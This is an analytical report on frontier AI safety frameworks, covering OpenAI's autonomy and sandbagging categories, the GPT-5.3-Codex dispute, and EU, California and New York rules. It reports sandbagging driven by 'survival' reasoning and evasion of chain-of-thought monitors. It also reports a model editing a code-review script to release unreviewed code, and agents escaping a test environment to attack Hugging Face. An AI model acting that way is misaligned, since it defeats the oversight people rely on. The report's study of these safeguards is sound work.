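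OpenAI put abilities on this list for two reasons. Some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the protections against the tracked dangers. Sandbagging is the clearest example. A model that hides its skill at biology is dangerous because of that skill, so it makes sense for OpenAI to respond by correcting the biology score.

The response to autonomous replication is much less useful, because OpenAI would only begin to track the ability and would still have to write a threshold and decide on safeguards. The definition is also very demanding, since a model that could copy itself and evade shutdown would not qualify unless its crimes together caused severe harm.

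Nuclear weapons present a different obstacle. OpenAI noted that much of the necessary information is classified and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Its researchers may never be able to finish this test without a government's help.

OpenAI promised to develop the threat models for every Research Category further, advance the science of measurement and invest "towards" rigorous evaluations, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It set no dates for this work. It also promised to review the research periodically, but did not say how often. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, would then consider whether the evidence justified a change. The only relevant promise with a deadline is to review the whole framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it.

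OpenAI also describes its responses for the Research Categories only as "potential", meaning that it might take them. For the Tracked Categories, it says it will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI promised to publish evaluations for each Tracked Category with its major releases but made no such promise for the Research Categories. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the first models under the new version, it rated both below High in all three Tracked Categories.

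### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Because it could not rule that level out, it applied its safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

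At this level, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which are meant to stop a model from working against OpenAI inside the company. OpenAI held that it was not required to have them for GPT-5.3-Codex. Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The accusation mattered legally because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

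The two sides disagreed about how to read one row of a table, which has separate columns for the High cybersecurity threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The safeguards column contains the misalignment requirement and does not mention autonomy. Long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, where OpenAI warned that a model able to get past its sandboxes or monitoring might, "in conjunction with" this autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

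The Midas Project interprets the wording to mean that a model that reaches the threshold needs everything in the safeguards column. OpenAI says the misalignment safeguards address a risk that arises only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

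The framework's potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report for models that are High in any Tracked Category. If every model at High in cybersecurity already needed misalignment safeguards, autonomy would add little for those models, which supports OpenAI's position. It would still add something for models that are High only in biology, so this argument is not decisive.

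An appendix on misaligned models favors the watchdog's reading. OpenAI lists several claims there that could show its safeguards to be sufficient. The first is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy evaluations. It would be odd to list low autonomy as a way to satisfy the requirement if low autonomy meant that the requirement did not apply. However, OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative and wrote it for all the Tracked Categories together.

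The disagreement mattered mainly because OpenAI, as it wrote in the system card, did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. A clear negative result on a good test would have either satisfied the requirement or shown that it did not apply. Without such a test, the watchdog's reading meant that OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, which it had no robust way to do, while OpenAI's reading meant that the safeguards could wait until there was evidence that the model had it.

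The published evidence gives reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex could have run a serious attack by itself, but does not rule it out. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. But when the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations, it solved none of the challenges. It also failed the simulated attack in which it had to avoid setting off a network's defenses.

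OpenAI also applied two different standards in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity, where it had tests with pass marks, because it could not rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, where it had no tests or pass marks, it was enough that the company did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. A cautious company would apply the stricter standard where its tests are worst, because uncertainty is greatest there.

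OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement another way, for example by showing that it would catch a misbehaving model. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, for five months. But it reviewed this activity only afterward, and it acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI also had an outside evaluation from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. GPT-5.3-Codex scored an average of 0.88 out of 1 on tasks that required it to sabotage another model. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

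OpenAI's reading is possible, and it may well be what the company meant in 2025. The Midas Project's best point is that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the document it published with the model. Anyone who had relied on the framework before then could reasonably have expected the safeguards.

### An attack that resembles the definition

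In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack lasting about two and a half days, in which hundreds of agents coordinated their actions. It adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. These are allegations, but OpenAI had itself disclosed that its models broke out and reached the internet.

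The attack closely resembles OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which uses a cyberattack as its example. But the damage may have been far below what OpenAI calls severe harm, and hundreds of agents together may manage what one cannot. The attack also involved different models, so it cannot show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It is still strong evidence that OpenAI's models were getting close to long-range autonomy, and that evidence came from an accident before OpenAI had announced a threshold for it. Fortune (2026) returned to the February dispute that month, in an article on experts who thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

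By September, OpenAI accepted that the duty applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, given the new model's cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously", the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment. OpenAI kept to its February reading, in which both abilities matter, and now found both present. It gave no autonomy score or cutoff in that passage. The autonomy finding may have made no practical difference, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a rating that requires safeguards during development anyway.

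This time OpenAI added substantial protections. It encrypted the model's saved versions and restricted access to them. It monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools, alerted people who could stop the work, and paused any work that did not comply. A new alignment evaluation could block internal use of a model before that use began. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack prompted its first stricter controls, which it strengthened after determining that the model might be Critical.

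### Tests without thresholds

OpenAI has developed tests for some of these dangers, but it has not used them to set thresholds comparable to High and Critical. It rated GPT-6 Astra in the same three Tracked Categories it named in April 2025.

OpenAI did define levels for several of the abilities in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for "loss of control", which combine how independently a model can work with how well it can deceive. OpenAI described these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

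| Research Category | Tests and findings for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Nearest level in the Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | GPT-5.3-Codex: substitute tests, ability not found. GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI cites its ability to act autonomously | All three loss-of-control tiers |
| Sandbagging | GPT-5.3-Codex: sometimes sandbagged on science questions. GPT-6 Astra: hid sandbagging from monitors when told to | An example in Tier 1 |
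| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | GPT-5.3-Codex: no test reported. GPT-6 Astra: sabotage tests included secretly moving protected weights | An example in Tier 3: acquiring resources despite countermeasures |
| Undermining Safeguards | GPT-5.3-Codex: 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage. GPT-6 Astra: often evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning | Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Nuclear and Radiological | GPT-5.3-Codex: no test reported | None; OpenAI was still developing threat models |

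OpenAI has done the most visible work on sandbagging. In February it published an update under that Research Category, as it had promised to do where feasible. Apollo had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

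OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor of its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor flagged nearly all of the questions that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deliberately failed. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also covers a model's actions, flagged almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

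This affects the Tracked Categories too, because a low score rules out a danger only if the model was trying. OpenAI planned to respond to sandbagging by overcoming it in testing or assuming a cautious upper bound. In some biology tests it counted refusals as correct, which gives an upper bound for a model that openly declines, but a model that deliberately picks wrong answers without saying so would still score low. OpenAI could reply that its definition of sandbagging covers propensity as well as ability, and that GPT-6 Astra had shown the ability when instructed to. That reply is fair only if OpenAI has another way to assess propensity, and the model's reasoning has become a less reliable way to do so.

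To test for undermining safeguards, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to do ordinary programming work while secretly carrying out a second task, such as disabling a monitor. The model was much better than its predecessor at evading monitors that had access only to its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions caught nearly every attempt, but the model sometimes kept OpenAI's regular system from raising its most urgent alert.

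Without such instructions, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, Astra edited a script that allowed releases only from reviewed code, so that it could release unreviewed code and finish a user's task. This is a small example of a model removing a safeguard that was in its way, though it is far less serious than a plan to escape control.

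Results like these could have helped OpenAI place the model in a loss-of-control tier. A model is in Tier 2 if it is broadly as capable as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor of its chain of thought. OpenAI would have had to weigh GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging results, which are evidence that it meets the second condition, against its failure to fool the monitor that saw its actions.

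OpenAI did not publish a decision. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and that the Midas Project considered this another violation. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had also written that it would use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it may have assigned them privately or decided that they were not yet usable. Either way, the public has descriptions of the levels and many pages of test results, but no cutoff that connects them.

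## July 2025 onward: what the law asks of a threshold without a test

OpenAI wrote its loss-of-control tiers to satisfy lawmakers in California and the European Union, who disagree on whether a developer may adopt a threshold before building a test for it. The EU's rules nearly forbid this for four named dangers. California allows it, and New York will from January 2027, but a developer can face a penalty there for describing its work inaccurately or breaking its own framework.

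### The European code and its "measurable" tiers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. They can show that they are doing this by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

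The Act's duties have applied to these developers since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

The code uses the term "systemic risk tier" for what other frameworks call a capability threshold. Signatories must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", make them "measurable", and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". They must outline the safeguards they would need for each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution,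 but they must explain their assumptions.

A signatory may use other criteria "if systemic risk tiers are not suitable for the systemic risk", but not for the four dangers the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code therefore requires Google and OpenAI to have a measurable tier for loss of control, the danger for which they have found it hardest to settle on a test.

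But the code does not define "measurable". It could mean that a test exists, or only that somebody could build one. OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category have the same ambiguity. The looser reading has some support, because a framework under the code describes "implemented and planned" measures, and a test could be among the planned ones.

The stricter reading fits better with what signatories must do before a release. They have to run evaluations that are at least state of the art for each systemic risk, compare the results with their tiers, and add a safety margin for problems such as a test that underestimates the model. They may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. A plan to build a test meets none of these requirements. A developer without a test for its highest tier could still release a model if it could show by other means, such as a good warning-sign evaluation, that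 the model was well below that tier. Under the code, developers therefore have some time to build the test, but less as their models get closer to the tier.

### California and New York leave the threshold to the developer

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reported. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of a 2024 bill the governor had vetoed.

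The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not itself set a capability threshold or name a test.

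New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. The two laws' text on thresholds is now almost identical, but New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it.

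| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | August 2, 2025 (under the AI Act) | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Regulator can enforce from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, within the code's rules on tiers | The developer | The developer |
| Must the threshold be measurable? | Yes, for the four named dangers | No such rule | No such rule |
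| Must the developer forecast when it will reach the next level? | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### "We are developing evaluations for this capability"

Suppose a developer's framework includes a threshold for a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The framework's only sentence about testing is "we are developing evaluations for this capability".

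In Europe, the AI Office could object to the threshold as written, because self-copying falls under loss of control, for which the developer needs a measurable tier. It could also ask the developer when it expects to reach that tier. A company that expects to pass it in six months and has no test would find it hard to explain how it will judge the risk by then. Before a release, the developer must also send the office a report with its evaluation results, its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If the developer still had no results, the office could use its access to the model to have someone else test it.

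The AI Office could not fine the developer for breaking the code alone, because the fines are for breaches of the Act. Even full adherence to the code does not conclusively show that a developer has complied with the Act, and a developer that has not signed may try to show compliance another way. To fine a company with no test, the office would have to argue that the company had failed to assess a systemic risk. That argument seems strong if the model is near the tier and weak if it is far below.

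California's attorney general would have much less to work with. If nobody at the company was working on the test, the sentence would be false, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general might learn of the problem from an employee, because the statute protects those who assess such risks if they report a violation.

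But the sentence would still be true if one engineer had been working on the test for three years without finishing it. The attorney general could not object that the test was late or that the company had released several stronger models in the meantime, unless the company had promised in its framework to wait. The company must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but if the framework contains no test, there may be little to summarize.

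The company could also delete the sentence. If the change was material, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 sets no standard for the quality of the justification. If the law had been in force earlier, it would have made Anthropic's 2023 promise of ASL-4 tests enforceable. Anthropic could probably still have withdrawn the promise as it did in March 2025, with a short explanation in a changelog, if it published the explanation conspicuously enough.

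From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to make the same arguments, and will also be able to argue that a single sentence about future tests hardly describes "in detail" how a developer assesses a threshold. The developer could answer that it has nothing more to describe. That answer would be more convincing if the developer had at least explained what the test would measure and what the developer would do until the test was ready.

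### How OpenAI wrote loss of control for the law

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on May 28, 2026, is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. It combines the two sets of legal definitions. Its description of loss of control takes the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the EU code and adds, from SB 53, models that evade their developer's control or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

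Writing for the law also lowered the level of harm that counts, from the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework to SB 53's figure of more than 50. The new document could therefore apply to an accident or attack far too small for the older one to cover.

The document names no test for loss of control. OpenAI wrote that its cyber tiers are "measurable thresholds" and that its weapons tiers quantify what a model can do, but it wrote only that its loss-of-control tiers describe a model's abilities. The highest of these three tiers includes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". That tier is very close to the Level 2 that Google had dropped from its framework a month earlier. OpenAI's later sabotage tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that measuring such a tier is hard but not impossible.

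OpenAI published no tiers for harmful manipulation, although it is one of the four dangers for which the EU code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI called its approach exploratory and argued that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, where much depends on who uses the model and how widely. The document also contains no forecast of when OpenAI will reach its next tier in any category. The missing parts may be in the full, unredacted framework, which the AI Office is entitled to see, but the public cannot check.

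A regulator has more definite language to use in one general passage, where OpenAI wrote that the models covered by the document are evaluated before deployment against "pre-determined" levels of performance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. If OpenAI had released a model without any such levels for loss of control, California's attorney general could argue that the company had not followed its own framework. OpenAI could reply that the passage describes the evaluations as a whole and does not promise such levels for every danger.

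Having two frameworks may limit what California can enforce. When announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". On that reading, the duty to comply might cover only the newer document, which would exclude OpenAI's promise in the older one to work toward tests for its Research Categories. The attorney general could answer that both documents fit SB 53's broad definition of a framework, and that OpenAI wrote that the two together describe its practices. The ban on misleading statements should in any case cover what OpenAI writes in either document.

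### Does the duty to comply reward vague promises?

In California, a developer that misses a deadline in its own framework could have to pay up to $1 million, but it doesn't run that risk with a promise that has no deadline. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to remove dates, numbers and words such as "will". The state laws could then make frameworks less informative than they were before anyone could enforce them.

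Some frameworks already allow this kind of leeway. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) concluded from this that a bad test result might not automatically lead xAI to pause. If xAI released a model after such a result, a regulator would have trouble showing that the company had broken its framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on unclear wording, although OpenAI had written that passage before SB 53 existed.

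Companies are vague for scientific reasons as well as out of legal caution. Anthropic argued in 2026 that it could not yet specify its evaluations in detail beforehand. The fines may also be too small to change much. For any company that SB 53 covers in full, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. In Europe, the limit of 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A large developer in California probably worries more about a lawsuit and the publicity around it than about the penalty.

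The main reply to the worry is that published text gives regulators something to enforce, however modest. Since the start of 2026, a company must publicly justify any material change and must not make misleading statements about its own compliance. Before then, it could quietly abandon a promise, and critics could only complain. If Google's Frontier Safety Framework is its framework under SB 53, the attorney general could ask Google to justify removing Level 2, which Google did not list as a change. Google might answer that the removal was not material because it had called the level illustrative.

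The reply is stronger in Europe because the code also has rules about content. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept, but that tiers set in advance keep them from adjusting that choice just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same case for deciding early which abilities would be unacceptable. This works only while the tiers don't change, and signatories can revise them if they explain how and why. A signatory must have its framework formally approved at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. If that deadline covers revisions, which is unclear, it would rule out a change like the one Anthropic made eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

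Enforcing what companies publish works well against those that lie about their promises or silently drop them, but it does little about those that promise almost nothing, because a regulator can hold them only to what they wrote. California could address this by requiring developers to give a date for every missing test, or a rule for what they will do until the test exists.

New York may be able to do part of this without a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state office that administers the RAISE Act consider additional reporting and publication requirements that help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly require developers to report each year which of their thresholds still lack a test and when they expect to have one. The office had opened registration for large developers by mid-November 2026, and the attorney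 general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

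## February to November 2026: Anthropic keeps thresholds and stops naming tests in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, less than two months after California's SB 53. The law lets developers decide how much to promise about tests. Anthropic's new policy keeps capability thresholds but names no tests in advance. The company wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that would show whether a model had passed a threshold. It had already withdrawn its promise to define the next level's tests beforehand in 2025, but this explanation applied to every threshold.

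Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 8, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Version 3.4 calls the policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a regulator might not be able to enforce the policy itself.

### What became of each threshold

| Danger | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
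|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training (CBRN-3) | The same, for chemical and biological weapons only | Unchanged |
| New weapons | Substantial help for a moderately resourced state program (CBRN-4) | Significant help for expert-backed teams, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | A model can replace the rare experts such a team would need |
| Automated junior research | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work (AI R&D-4) | None | None |
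| Faster AI progress | Two years of progress in one (AI R&D-5) | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | AI progress doubles its pace, or AI can replace all research staff |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Covered through AI R&D-4 | AI with wide access and enough skill to make sabotage plausible | Renamed, otherwise unchanged |
| Cyberattacks | Under investigation | None | None |

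On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

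Dropping the AI R&D-4 threshold removed little protection. Crossing it mainly required Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, and version 3.0 requires the company to report on those risks regularly. But outsiders lost a threshold they could easily understand. Whether an AI system can do a junior researcher's job is a much simpler question than whether it could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

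### Arguments instead of tests

For each threshold, Anthropic now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make and lets the developer choose the evidence. At the threshold for known weapons, for instance, a developer should argue strongly that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This was a large change from its earlier commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must delay a model past the automated research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet argue strongly that the risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong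 safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Neither situation applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic publishes its own arguments in Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. Each report must cover the evidence about Anthropic's models, whether the company believes it has crossed any threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

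The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument from eight claims, among them that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. Critics can dispute one claim at a time, which is harder with a bare statement that a model is safe. But Campos's 2023 complaint about words such as "unlikely" still applies to the claims as worded.

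Anthropic acknowledged that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and that outside bodies should ideally judge the assessments. Its policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold. Version 3.2 also gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

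The reports have nevertheless revealed problems that no capability test would have found. Anthropic's best-documented threshold decision led it to announce ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, according to an article carried by the brokerage Webull. The public learned of the gap because the new policy required regular reports.

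The other new element is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Anthropic described them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its own progress. Among the goals with deadlines, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to find at least as many serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic was only moderately confident it would succeed. It compared its automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and marked the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

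That goal was demanding because Anthropic had to beat the outsiders' results. Two other goals were easier. On April 2, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects' work.

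When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave five examples of roadmap goals, and none was to build a test for a capability threshold. It could have set a nonbinding target date in the roadmap for a test of the novel weapons threshold. The company would still have been free to change its methods, and outsiders could have seen whether the test was late.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy, it hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened. Models had come close to thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

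Anthropic's main example is biology, where it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But, as Righetti had argued in 2024, passing such tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive wet-laboratory trial, in which people handle real biological materials. The results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A six-month trial that began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have ended after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

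A slow trial can still show that a model is dangerous. If people clearly got closer to a weapon with an old model's help, its stronger successors would probably help them at least as much, so the finding would still apply. A negative result can become outdated, because the next model may give help that the old one could not. In the announcement, Anthropic mainly complained that it could not convince others that the danger was real. The ambiguity of the results was a bigger obstacle to convincing them than the delay.

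Ambiguous results are also a weak reason to stop naming tests. In May 2025, cutoffs chosen in advance helped Anthropic act on a borderline score for Opus 4, when the safeguards were ready and the burden of acting was bearable.

It did not expect this to hold at higher levels. Anthropic argued that the stronger safeguards in its old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes SL5, RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, as "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. The example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic's own recommendations for novel weapons and automated research call for security roughly in line with SL4, the next level down, though that may still be very hard to achieve.

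Anthropic also blamed politics, writing that governments had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety. It added that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic was right to reject that option, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it in name only. But its arguments about cost and competition support dropping the promise to pause, not leaving the tests unnamed. It could still have published a provisional test and cutoff for each threshold, so that everyone would know what result would lead it to announce that a model had crossed one.

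### What counts as doubling the pace of research

The automated research threshold is the most important one in the new policy because the rules on outside review and delays depend on it. Anthropic considers it met under either of two conditions, one of which is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

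The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering rather than from more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

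In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9x (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for a scaleup of about 81x (9 × 9).

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year (81 ÷ 3). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic research has to run at triple speed for overall progress to double. At double speed, the total scaleup would be 27x (3 × 9), or a year and a half of normal progress. The normal yearly scaleup of 9x is only an illustration, and is well below the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated in 2025.

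These figures show why it matters what doubles. Anthropic's version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic chose progress in capabilities, which is the more demanding reading because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

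In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in human research. Suppose easy discoveries run out, so that human researchers alone would progress at half the old rate, but AI tools keep the company at its old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

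This is difficult partly because the acceleration condition no longer concerns a single model. Evaluators can score one model on a set of research tasks, but to measure the pace of progress they need results from several generations of models. They then have to explain why the pace changed and compare it with the progress people would have made without AI, which nobody can observe directly once researchers use AI every day.

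Anthropic also dropped its 2024 rule that a model counted as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, the automated research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. When the evidence is this uncertain, that change in the burden of proof could easily decide whether a model counts as over the threshold.

### From "not crossed" to "met"

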